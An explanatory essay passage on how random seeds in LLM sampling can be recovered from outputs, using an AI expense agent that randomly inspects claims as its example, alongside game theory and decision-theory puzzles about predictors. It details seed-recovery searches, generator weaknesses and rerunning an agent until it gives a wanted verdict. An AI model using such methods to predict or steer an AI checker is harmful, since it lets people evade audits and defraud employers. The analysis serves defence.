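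Methods for checking providers also differ in whether they use the seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Zhu and colleagues that doesn't need it. The test checks whether one answer from the provider looks typical of a set of answers, usually 100, from the checker's own copy of the model. This can reveal that the provider is running a different model, but a great many answers would pass. When the provider and checker share a seed, an honest provider has almost no choice of tokens.

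By sampling the model repeatedly, the employee can learn the agent's choice only if the model chooses without a fresh random draw, as it does at temperature zero or when every request uses the same seed. Otherwise, the employee can learn only which claims the agent is less likely to inspect, such as the sandwich (probability 0.1) rather than the helicopter ride (probability 0.6).

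## Working out an unknown seed from a model's outputs

An employee who can rerun the agent but lacks the seed may be able to work it out from choices the agent has already made. A generator with a short seed can produce only a limited number of streams, and each choice rules out some of them. After enough choices only one seed fits, and anyone who has it can compute the rest of the stream.

### How each choice rules out seeds

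With inverse-transform sampling, an observer who knows the model's probabilities can tell from a token which segment of the line the draw landed in. In the toy example, the generator has sixteen seeds, four people asked for the breakfast sentence, and the observer doesn't know that the seed was 11. The first answer is "tea", so the first draw was between 0.5 and 0.8, and only seeds 1, 5, 8, 11 and 14 produce such a draw. The second answer is "coffee", which requires a second draw below 0.5 and leaves only 11 and 14. The third answer is "tea". Seed 14 would have produced "coffee", so the seed is 11, and the observer knows that the fourth person will get "milk".

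A token with probability $p$ fits about a share $p$ of the seeds, so unlikely tokens rule out the most. It is convenient to measure this in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates and a token with probability $p$ provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. From the expense agent, "inspect" provides 2.32 bits and "approve" only 0.32. The average per decision is

$$0.2 \log_2 5 + 0.8 \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.72$$

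Identifying a 32-bit seed takes 32 bits of information. At 0.72 bits per decision, about 45 decisions from one stream provide that much, though a wrong seed may still match them as well as the right one. If nine of the 45 decisions are inspections, about 0.7 wrong seeds remain on average. After sixty decisions in the same proportion, the average is 0.0004.

The decisions don't have to be consecutive. An employee who sees only the decisions on their own claims can still use them if they know how many draws the server made in between. The employee can also search without knowing where in the stream the first decision fell, but with a million possible starting points, they need another 20 bits, or about 28 more decisions, and have a million times as many combinations to test.

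If the server's seed is known, only those 20 bits remain to be worked out. vLLM uses seed 0 by default. If a small server keeps that default, handles one request at a time and has generated fewer than a million tokens since it started, about 28 decisions would be enough to work out how far its random stream has run.

### Recovering seeds from longer texts

A written answer contains many more choices than a yes-or-no decision, so a single answer can be enough to work out the seed. Mächtle and colleagues demonstrated this with llama.cpp. They developed their seed search so that a receiver could read a message hidden in the seed, but it works equally well for an unintended recipient.

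The experiments used six models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters and five types of text: English news, German news, short stories, answers to medical questions, and computer programs. In the first experiment, the searcher knew the prompt. Each model wrote 125 texts of up to 500 tokens, 750 in all, with its default settings and a new random seed for each text.

To recover a seed, the searcher gives the prompt to the same model, computes the probabilities for the first token, and applies the same temperature and filters. The searcher then notes the segment that belongs to the token in the text, adds that token to the input, and repeats the process for the next one. Meanwhile, a GPU starts with a list of all 4.3 billion seeds and deletes any seed whose draw for a token lands outside that token's segment. The search succeeds if the only seed left is the right one.

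The searcher sees text rather than tokens, so they can't tell whether the model wrote "Hello" as a single token or as "Hell" followed by "o". The two versions use different numbers of random draws, so the searcher follows both until no candidate seed fits one of them, which usually happens within a few tokens.

The search found the seed for 84.5% of the texts, in 34 seconds on average on one Nvidia H200. The success rate ranged from 76.8% for Gemma 3 to 93.6% for Llama 3.2, but it varied more by type of text than by model.

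| Type of text | Tokens with no real alternative | Seeds recovered |
|---|---|---|
| English news | 5.2% | 97.3% |
| German news | 6.7% | 96.0% |
| Short stories | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Medical answers | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| Computer programs | 24.4% | 56.7% |

Programs did worst because so much of a program is predictable. After an opening bracket and its contents, the closing bracket has a probability close to 1, so nearly every seed would produce it. Of the 116 failures, 72 ended without a unique seed, typically for this reason. In the other 44, the text could be divided into tokens in so many ways that the search reached its 100-second limit.

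vLLM's exponential trick doesn't divide a line into segments, but a searcher can run the sampler with each candidate seed and count how often it picks the token in the text. Mächtle and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that this works, though they give no success rates for it.

### Recovering a seed without the prompt

An employee who doesn't know the agent's private instructions gets slightly wrong probabilities, and therefore slightly wrong segment boundaries. Some of the right seed's draws then fall outside their expected segments, so a search that requires every draw to match would reject that seed.

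For this case, Mächtle and colleagues score each seed by how many of its draws land in the right segment, and choose the one with the highest score. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong seed matches half the tokens by chance and the right one matches 70%. In a text of 100 tokens, the right seed scores 70, but the best of over four billion wrong seeds scores about 80. In a text of 600 tokens, the right seed scores 420 and the best wrong one only about 375, because the share of tokens matched by chance varies less in a longer text. In the measured results, the search almost never succeeded at 100 tokens. By 600 to 800 tokens, it succeeded every time for most combinations of model and text type.

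At the longest length tested, the search recovered every seed in 24 of the 30 combinations. Programs were again the main exception, and for two models the search never recovered a seed from a program. Testing all the seeds took about 12 seconds per text. Computing the segments beforehand takes about as long as generating the text did.

The searcher doesn't have to guess the missing prompt. Mächtle and colleagues tried an empty prompt, the phrase "Continue the following text:" and a prompt that GPT-4o wrote to fit the text. GPT-4o's prompt gave segments no closer to the true ones than the empty prompt did.

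These results come from a temperature of 1.1, which makes the seed easier to find. An earlier test covered a range of temperatures but searched only a million seeds, an easier task. The search succeeded in up to 74% of cases at temperature 1.1, 42 to 46% at 0.7, fewer than 20% at 0.5, and none at 0.1. At a low temperature, the most likely token's segment covers almost the whole line, so almost any seed fits the output. But a low temperature also makes the agent easier to predict without a seed, so lowering it doesn't help an operator defend against prediction.

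Both searches require the complete, unedited text, the sampling settings, and either a copy of the model or an API that returns token probabilities. If the prompt is unknown, the top-p filter must be off, because with it on, llama.cpp skips some draws and the searcher can't tell which. There must also be few enough possible seeds to try them all. A company that runs an open model in llama.cpp meets most of these conditions, but an expense agent that publishes only its decisions does not provide the text.

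### What a recovered seed predicts

Recovering the seed of a finished answer explains a choice that is already public. It predicts later choices in only three situations.

The simplest case is when the operator sends the same seed with every request. The employee can then find the seed from one long answer and, if they have the other inputs, use it to replay any new claim before filing.

In the second case, a server takes the draws for all requests from one continuing stream. With the seed, the employee can work out the whole stream, but on a busy server they still can't tell which part their next claim will use.

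The third is when later seeds follow from earlier ones. If the operator numbers its requests and uses the numbers as seeds, anyone who recovers one seed can work out the rule. A less obvious mistake is to pick a new 32-bit seed for each request with Python's `random` module. These seeds are consecutive outputs of a Mersenne Twister, so although they look unrelated, 624 of them are enough to compute all the later ones. Recovering 624 seeds from published answers would take about six hours at 34 seconds each.

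If each request gets a fresh seed from the computer's random device, as in llama.cpp by default, a seed recovered from one report doesn't help an employee predict the agent's random choices in the next. At best, an employee who could watch the agent write several hundred tokens of reasoning might find the seed just before the decision, but by then they would already have filed the claim.

The same applies to an agent that answers in one word. Each decision reveals 0.72 bits about its own seed, and when every decision uses a new seed, the information from different decisions can't be combined to work out any one seed.

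### Ordinary and cryptographic generators

A longer seed makes it impractical to try every seed, but an opponent may not need to. The structure of many generators lets someone calculate their internal state, the numbers they hold in memory, from a stretch of output. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, explain that an ordinary generator is considered good enough if its output passes a set of statistical tests. A cryptographic generator has to pass every test a computer could run in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has thought of yet. This is equivalent to requiring that no computation that runs in a reasonable time can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

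The Mersenne Twister meets only the first standard. It stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each, and each output is a scrambled copy of one of them. The scrambling is public and reversible, so anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can predict all later ones. A token reveals only roughly where the draw fell, so this method would need far more than 624 tokens. For llama.cpp, the seed is easier to work out, because the program fills all 624 numbers, almost 20,000 bits, from a 32-bit seed.

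NumPy uses a generator called PCG64 by default. Its designer said that predicting it should be "challenging", but never claimed that it was cryptographic. PCG64 multiplies a 128-bit number called the state by a constant, adds another 128-bit number called the increment, and scrambles the result into a 64-bit output. Bouillaguet and colleagues found a way to work out the state faster than trying every possibility. They guess a few dozen of its bits and use the rule for the next state to calculate the rest, discarding most wrong guesses early.

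"Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator" shows how to work out a PCG generator's seed from its outputs. If the generator's increment has its default value, the attack needs three outputs and 20 minutes on one processor. If the increment is also secret, as it normally is in NumPy, the attack needs 64 outputs and about 20,000 hours of processor time, which can be spread over many machines. PCG's designer sent the researchers test streams, and they sent back the correct seeds the next day.

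Philox uses the seed as the key of a simple cipher and encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a GPU can compute any part of the stream without computing the parts before it. Full-strength ciphers used this way make good cryptographic generators. But Bouillaguet and colleagues write that scientific programs often use weakened or custom ciphers for speed, and they presume that the custom ones are weak. That is a reason not to rely on Philox for secrecy, but it is not an attack like the one on PCG64.

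Philox seeds in PyTorch can be 64 bits long. At 12 seconds for all 32-bit seeds, trying every 64-bit seed would take one GPU about 1,600 years, or 1,600 GPUs about one year. The exponential trick would make the search slower still, since every token needs many random numbers. But the length only helps if the operator picks the seed at random from the full range, because a search would find a seed like 42 almost immediately.

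### Which generator vLLM uses

Two papers from 2026 disagree about which random number generator vLLM uses. Mächtle and colleagues say it uses Philox. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Mersenne Twister as the default in vLLM, PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers and TensorRT-LLM, another serving program.

For Nvidia GPUs, where most large models run, the evidence favours Philox as the generator. vLLM's standard routine on these GPUs gets its random numbers from PyTorch, which documents a GPU generator function called `philox_state` that returns a seed and a position in the stream. You et al. may have had older or different hardware in mind. Users in a PyTorch forum thread, *Pytorch Random Number Generation Algorithm*, noted that the GPU code once included a variant of the Mersenne Twister, until a change left Philox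 as the only generator. PyTorch still uses a Mersenne Twister on CPUs.

vLLM on ordinary processors is a third case. The current code draws a new 31-bit seed from PyTorch for every token it picks, and expands it into noise for the whole vocabulary with a small generator called SplitMix64. In an earlier version, the noise could come directly from PyTorch. An opponent who wants to recover a vLLM server's seed therefore has to know its hardware and version as well as its settings.

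### Matching pennies with a limited supply of coin tosses

A cleverer generator might seem able to protect a 32-bit seed. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, none can. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, a paper that first appeared in 2011, proved this for matching pennies played over many rounds. In a single round, Even is safe with one fair coin toss, so $n$ rounds take $n$ tosses, or $n$ random bits. Suppose Even has only $k$ bits and stretches them into $n$ choices by some rule that Odd knows. Odd can then win at least

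$$1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

pennies per round on average. With a 32-bit seed and 1,000 rounds, Even loses 0.968 pennies per round, almost as much as if Odd had known the seed from the beginning.

Before the first round, Odd lists all $2^k$ possible seeds and the choices each would lead to. In every round, Odd counts how many of the remaining seeds lead to heads and how many to tails, assumes Even will show the more common result, and shows the opposite side. Once Even's penny is visible, Odd crosses out every seed that doesn't lead to the side Even showed.

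To see why this works so well, let $p$ be the majority's share of the remaining seeds. All of them are equally likely, so Odd wins with probability $p$ and gains $2p - 1$ pennies on average. Odd also learns something about the seed. The list shrinks to a share $p$ of its length if the majority was right and to $1-p$ if it was wrong, which is worth an average of

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

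bits. The proof depends on the fact that pennies and bits together always come to at least one per round:

$$(2p - 1) + H(p) \geq 1 \quad \text{for } \tfrac{1}{2} \leq p \leq 1$$

If the vote is tied, Odd breaks even on average but learns one bit, and if it is unanimous, Odd wins a penny but learns nothing. In between, the expected pennies and bits add up to more than one. At $p = 0.8$, for example, they are 0.6 pennies and 0.72 bits, for a total of 1.32. Over $n$ rounds, the total is therefore at least $n$ on average. The seed contains only $k$ bits, so Odd wins at least $n - k$ pennies on average.

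Even can't do better than this bound, and can match it without a generator. Even could toss a coin for each of the first 32 rounds and then show heads for the other 968. Odd would average zero over the first 32 rounds and win every round after that, which again gives an average of 0.968 per round. So against an unlimited opponent, stretching the seed is no better for Even than using the 32 random tosses directly and then playing predictably.

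Budinich and Fortnow also showed that if both players have $(1-\gamma)n$ random bits, the game has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than $\gamma$ per round by switching strategies. With fewer bits, no such equilibrium exists.

### Why a short seed can be enough

Odd's vote takes an enormous amount of computing when the seed is long. A 32-bit seed has about four billion candidates, which a GPU can count in seconds, but a 256-bit seed has about $10^{77}$. Even may therefore be safe with a seed of only 256 bits if Odd has limited computing power and no shortcut.

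Whether shortcuts always exist depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication is the usual example, because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but no one has published a fast method for ordinary computers to find the primes from their product. Similarly, a generator must make it easy to compute the stream from the seed but hard to work back to the seed. In 1999, Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

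Budinich and Fortnow applied this to the game. They limited both players to computations whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. If one-way functions exist, each player can use just $n^\delta$ random bits, for any positive $\delta$, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy. With $\delta = 1/2$, for example, each player uses a thousand random bits for a million rounds.

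Suppose Even plays the output of a cryptographic generator and Odd has a fast program that wins some round noticeably more than half the time. Anyone could then test whether a list of heads and tails came from the generator or from real coins by playing the program against the list and checking whether it wins that round. Against real coins, it would win exactly half the time. The program would therefore be a fast test that the generator fails, but by definition no such test exists for a cryptographic generator.

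Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, every generator has a fast predictor, and a player gains by switching to it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the safety of a short seed depends on assuming that they do. Banks, browsers and messaging apps rely on the same assumption.

The theorem applies when the number of rounds is large enough, and doesn't establish how long a seed has to be in practice. It doesn't make a 32-bit seed safe, because an opponent can try every possible seed, whichever generator is used. The paper has one exception. A player with a very short seed is safe if the opponent has a fixed limit on computing time and the player may compute for longer, because the player can then use a generator too slow for the opponent to run on every seed. That time limit is a poor assumption for an employee who can spend a whole weekend on the search.

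### Games that need fewer random bits

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extended the result to other games. If equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, needs at least $\beta$ random bits in a single round, then $n$ rounds against an opponent with unlimited computing power need at least $n\beta$ bits. Suppose the dispute between the company and the employee is such a game, and the only equilibrium is to inspect with probability 1/5. A thousand claims then need about 720 bits. A 32-bit seed lasts for 45 claims, which is also the number of decisions needed to identify the seed.

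They also proved that if one-way functions don't exist, then in nearly all repeated zero-sum games a player with ordinary computing power could profit from an opponent who has too few random bits. The proof only guarantees a small profit, from one well-predicted round, and they leave open how much more such a player could win.

Some non-zero-sum games need only a fixed number of random bits, however long they last. Hubáček and colleagues give an example that adds two options, "cooperate" and "punish", to matching pennies. Both players get 3 in every round in which they both cooperate. A player who shows a penny while the other cooperates gets 6, but the other then punishes for the rest of the game, so the cheat gets at most −3 in each later round. In equilibrium, both cooperate until the last round and then toss a coin each, so even a thousand-round game needs only one coin toss per player.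 Cheating earlier gains a player an extra 3 once but loses at least that much later.

In the example, the threat of punishment replaces most of the randomness because each player sees what the other did after every round. A company can threaten to dismiss anyone who files a false claim, but it still needs random inspections. It only discovers a false claim by inspecting it, so an employee who can predict the inspections can avoid dismissal.

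### Two cases of seeds that were too small

Attackers have exploited short seeds outside language models. Bouillaguet and colleagues recount a bug, discovered in 2008, in Debian Linux's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL was supposed to seed its random number generator with unpredictable data from several sources, but the bug left only the number that the operating system assigns to each running program. That number has at most 16 bits, so an attacker had to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Although the generator was designed for cryptography, its small seed led to practical attacks on SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and SSL, which encrypted web traffic.

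A closer parallel to the expense agent is an online poker game from 1999. ASF Software, whose program dealt the cards for several poker sites, had published its shuffling method to convince players that it was fair. Researchers at Reliable Software Technologies, a software security company, read it and noticed that the program seeded its generator with the number of milliseconds since midnight. A deck of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, but a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds, so the program could produce at most that many shuffles. By matching their clock to the server's, the researchers narrowed the possible shuffles to about 200,000.

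In Texas hold 'em, a player sees their own two cards and then three face-up cards on the table. There are about 312 million ways to deal five cards in order, so the chance that any of the 200,000 wrong seeds would produce the same five cards is about 1 in 1,600. The researchers wrote a program that took these five cards, found the matching shuffle in real time, and displayed every other player's hand and the cards still to come.

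## What a correct prediction is worth to an opponent

An employee who can predict the agent's decisions gains only if the prediction changes what they file. Suppose a false claim earns the employee 100 euros if nobody inspects it and costs them 500 if somebody does. An honest claim only repays what the employee spent, so the employee gains nothing from it.

### What the employee earns

If the agent inspects one claim in five and the employee can't tell which, a false claim is worth

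$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 500 = -20$$

on average, so the employee does better to stay honest. The break-even inspection rate is 1/6, so 1/5 leaves a small margin.

An employee who knows every draw in advance files a false claim when the agent will approve it and an honest one when the agent will inspect it. They never pay the 500, and they earn 0.8 × 100 = 80 per claim on average. Raising the inspection rate reduces this gain but doesn't eliminate it unless the agent inspects every claim. At a rate of 1/2, an ordinary employee would lose 200 on average per false claim, but one who knows the draws would still earn 50 per claim.

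The company may not notice, because the accountant still checks a fifth of the claims and finds nothing wrong with them, just as he would if all the staff were honest.

Even a poor forecast can be profitable, because a false claim makes money on average whenever the chance of inspection is below 1/6. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a replay that ended in "approve" left a 12.6% chance of inspection, so a false claim would earn about 24 on average. Four in five replays end in "approve", so replaying is worth just under 20 per claim.

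*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a general formula for the value of such information. It is the average payoff of a player who sees the other player's move and responds as well as possible each time, minus the best average payoff they could get without seeing it. For the employee with perfect foresight, this is 80 − 0 = 80, which is the most they should be willing to pay for a forecast. In matching pennies, it is one penny per round.

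### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the move

If employees know that the agent inspects one claim in five, but not which ones, cheating still doesn't pay, so the company could publish the rate.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) names these two kinds of knowledge. In mixed-strategy simulation, the predictor learns the probability of each of the agent's possible actions. In pure-strategy simulation, the predictor learns the action itself, including the result of any random draw. Running the agent thousands of times without its seed is close to mixed-strategy simulation, while a successful replay with the seed is pure-strategy simulation.

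In one example, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice. The robot plays each of the three moves with probability 1/3. Alice learns only these probabilities from mixed-strategy simulation, and they don't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns which move the robot will make, so she wins every game.

Suppose Bob rolls a die at home to decide whether to send a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper or one that always plays scissors. Both kinds of simulation then reveal the move, because Bob made the random choice before the robot existed. A company makes the same mistake if it draws lots on Monday and writes the chosen claim numbers into the agent's instructions. An employee with a copy of the agent and its instructions doesn't need a seed to learn which claims were chosen, because every run gives the same answer.

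Knowing the inspection probabilities can also help the employee if they are too low to deter false claims. At temperature 0.8, the expense agent inspects only 15% of claims, so a false claim earns about 10 on average instead of losing 20. If the agent inspects 10% of sandwich claims and the stakes are the same, a false sandwich claim earns 40 on average.

Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that in a zero-sum game, whatever pure-strategy simulation costs, the predictor does at least as well as in the original equilibrium and the predicted player does no better. In one of their examples, each player picks a whole number from 1 to $N$, and the predictor wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 otherwise. With ten numbers, the predictor loses 0.8 per round on average without simulation, and wins 1 every round if simulation is free.

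### A robot that gains by being predictable

Many dealings are not zero-sum, and in those a player may want to be predictable. In the trust game from the 2024 paper, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. If she trusts it with the money, it can either cooperate and split the profit with her or defect and keep her money. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

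| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, a robot that Alice trusts earns more by defecting. Alice knows this and walks out, and both get nothing.

Now let Alice pay 2 to learn what the robot will actually do. If she always paid, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, but then she could save the 2 by trusting it without looking, which would tempt Bob to send one that defects. The equilibrium balances these temptations:

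- Alice trusts without looking one time in five and simulates otherwise. A defecting robot then earns 100 × 1/5 = 20 on average, exactly what a cooperating robot earns, so Bob is willing to send either.
- Bob's robot defects 2% of the time. Trusting without looking then costs Alice 100 × 0.02 = 2 more on average than trusting only when the robot will cooperate, which equals the price of a simulation, so she is willing to do either.

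Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20, so both are better off when Alice can predict what Bob's robot will do. In the 2023 paper's version, which has higher stakes and a simulation price of 7, the robot defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six. If the price is lower, Bob's robot defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her rate only has to keep Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

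Simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. There is still an equilibrium in which Bob's robot usually defects and Alice walks out without checking.

### Why seeing only the probabilities fails here

Suppose instead that when Alice gives up 2 to simulate the robot, she learns only its probability of cooperating. Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates and considers switching to one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates the new robot, she still trusts it, because trusting it gives her an average of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8. Bob's average then rises from 20 to 20.8.

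Bob can repeat this step. If the robot cooperates with probability $x$, trusting it is worth

$$20x - 100(1-x) = 120x - 100$$

to Alice. At $x = 102/120$, or 85%, she earns just enough to recover the price of the simulation. But by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent that money, so Bob can go down to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where trusting it is worth exactly zero.

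Alice can foresee that simulating would leave her 2 worse off than walking out, so she doesn't simulate. Without the threat of simulation, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the same as in the game without simulation.

Bob is therefore worse off when Alice can't predict his coin, because he can then defect with a small probability and she can't tell when he will. If she can see his actual move in advance, she avoids his defection whenever she checks. Kovařík and colleagues extend this negative result to a large class of games in which the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting. In those games, mixed-strategy simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players.

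### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation can help in another version, where Alice can also trust the robot partially. She keeps part of her money out of its reach, for example by registering her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks, and the robot can't tell whether she has done so.

If she trusts the robot partially, she and Bob get 10 each when it cooperates, but she loses 25 and Bob gains 25 when it defects. The payoffs for full trust and walking out are the same as in the first game.

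Bob can lower the cooperation rate as before, but now he has to stop earlier. Alice prefers full trust to partial trust only if

$$20x - 100(1-x) \geq 10x - 25(1-x)$$

which means that $x$ must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Just below that rate, she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average falls from about 29 to 12. At 88.2%, either kind of trust earns Alice 5.9, which is more than a simulation costs.

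If Bob always sent this robot, Alice would learn nothing from a simulation and wouldn't pay for one. In equilibrium, he occasionally sends a robot that always defects. With a simulation price of 2, he does this 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

### Passwords, and a predictor who loses

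Sometimes cooperation depends on keeping one random choice secret. In an example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a company together and earn 100 each. One then protects their share with a random four-letter password, which the other can try to guess. A correct guess doubles the thief's total to 200, while a wrong one leads to prison and a payoff of −999.

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the potential thief doesn't try to guess, and the owner starts the company. If the thief can easily foresee the actual password, the owner expects a theft and refuses to start the company, which leaves both worse off. With mixed-strategy simulation, the thief learns only that the password is random, so the owner still starts the company. Kovařík and colleagues combine this example with the partial-trust game into a game where mixed-strategy simulation can help both players but pure-strategy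 simulation can't.

Foresight can also harm the person who has it. The 2023 paper gives this game, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left, because left gives him a higher payoff whatever Alice does. Alice plays down, so she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob knows that Alice will simulate him and see his move before she chooses, he plays right instead. Her best reply is up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2. Alice would therefore be better off if Bob knew that she couldn't simulate him. When simulation is free, the left-down outcome is still a possible equilibrium, but if somebody pays Alice to simulate, the only equilibrium is the one in which Bob gets 2.

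The expense agent is more like the password than the trust game, because the company has no reason to let the employee foresee an inspection. Publishing the inspection rate is enough to deter cheating.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Philosophers have discussed predictors at length since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the puzzle, a predictor examines a person and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expects them to take both. The person then chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

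Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by the results a person should expect, given that they choose it. It recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

A person can exploit the predictor by choosing with a coin whose outcome it can't foresee. Suppose the predictor sees only the person's probabilities and fills the opaque box if they are more likely to take one box than two. Someone who takes one box with probability 0.51 always gets the million and also gets the extra $1,000 49% of the time. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize.

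Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sees no good reason for this stipulation, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. But Neal agrees that an unpredictable coin changes the problem. Suppose half of all people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. Yet anyone who has settled on 0.8 can work out before the draw that the million is in the box.

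Neal also discusses a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that lets the person choose at random and keeps the original disagreement. If the predictor expects the person to take one box with probability $p$, it puts the million in the box with probability $p$. Evidential theory then recommends $p = 1$ and causal theory $p = 0$.

A predictor that can foresee the coin toss needs none of these rules. Neal imagines one that simulates a person's thoughts and surroundings in enough detail to include the toss. It might also predict random choices that people make in their heads. For example, someone could use their phone number like a seed and take one box if its digits add up to an even number. They don't know the answer until they add up the digits, but a predictor that simulates their thoughts could do the sum first.

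### Death in Damascus with a coin

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) popularized a story among philosophers in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. In the paper's version, Death works from an appointment book based on a very reliable prediction, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Once he decides to stay, he has reason to think that the book names Damascus and that he should leave, but deciding to leave gives him the same reason to stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) calls this problem decision instability.

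In 2014, Arif Ahmed added a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to choose the city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the man assigns probability $d$ to the book naming Damascus. Under causal theory, going to Aleppo is worth $10d$, staying is worth $10(1-d)$, and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. One of the cities is always worth at least 5, so the coin is never the best choice. Under evidential theory, both cities are worth about zero, because Death will almost certainly be in whichever one the man picks, so the coin is the best choice at any fee below 5.

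Ahmed concluded that causal theory is wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that problems of this kind show both causal and evidential theory to be wrong, and uses them to support a third theory. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models a similar case formally and also finds that evidential theory recommends using the coin. But if Death can foresee how the coin will land, using it doesn't help the man and he just loses the fee, so evidential theory no longer recommends it.

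In a blog post called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the man may have a second random device, since something in him has to break the tie if his reasoning leaves him exactly undecided. The table shows how followers of the two theories do on average, depending on what Death can foresee.

| Death can foresee | Follower of causal theory | Follower of evidential theory |
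|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In Ahmed's case, where Death can foresee only the tie-break, Schwarz doubts that causal theory recommends indecision. An undecided man expects to die, so every definite option looks better to him than staying undecided. But once he is sure that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better because it saves the fee. No choice is stable, and causal theory may have no answer.

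*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a man who chooses with pseudorandom numbers that he can't predict but Death can. This lets him hold consistent beliefs about what he will do, but it doesn't help him escape Death.

### Replies from those who would refuse the coin

Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends causal theory with several arguments. One builds on William Harper's suggestion that a causal reasoner can become a chance device by remaining undecided. If so, the man has no reason to pay for a coin toss. He could also toss his own coin. Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) objects that a related defence, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many cases.

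Lu also doubts that Death could foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Statistics about the man's past wouldn't be enough, because he has never been in this situation before, and a simulation of his reasoning would end in the same indecision. This doubt is reasonable about a person, but an opponent could easily have this ability against a software agent. The agent could break ties with a generator whose seed the opponent knows, and get its coin flips from a physical device that the opponent can't predict.

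Lu's last argument compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick at the last moment, but using it leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face for clues, Lu thinks the kicker should use the gadget, because it makes those clues useless. In the second case, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is then pointless, because it can't change where the goalkeeper will dive, and argues that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

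An evidential theorist would reply that kickers who use the gadget score half the time even against the second goalkeeper, while the others almost never score. The company doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it chooses the agent's source of randomness before the employee makes any forecast, and its choice affects what the employee can foresee. Under both theories, it should therefore pay for unpredictable draws if they cost less than the fraud they prevent. They would prevent 80 euros of fraud per claim if every employee could otherwise foresee the inspections and took advantage of it.

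## Choosing the outcome instead of predicting it

Someone who can discard a model's decisions and run it again doesn't need to predict them. Suppose the manager who runs the expense agent wants it to inspect an employee who has complained about her. She submits his claim, and if the agent approves it, she deletes the answer and resubmits the claim until the agent decides to inspect it. She doesn't need to know the seed, and even a perfect physical source of randomness wouldn't stop her.

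### Rerunning until the answer suits

If an outcome has probability $p$ and every run gets a fresh draw, the chance that it never appears in $k$ runs is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Wanted outcome | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" (probability 0.8) | 80% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
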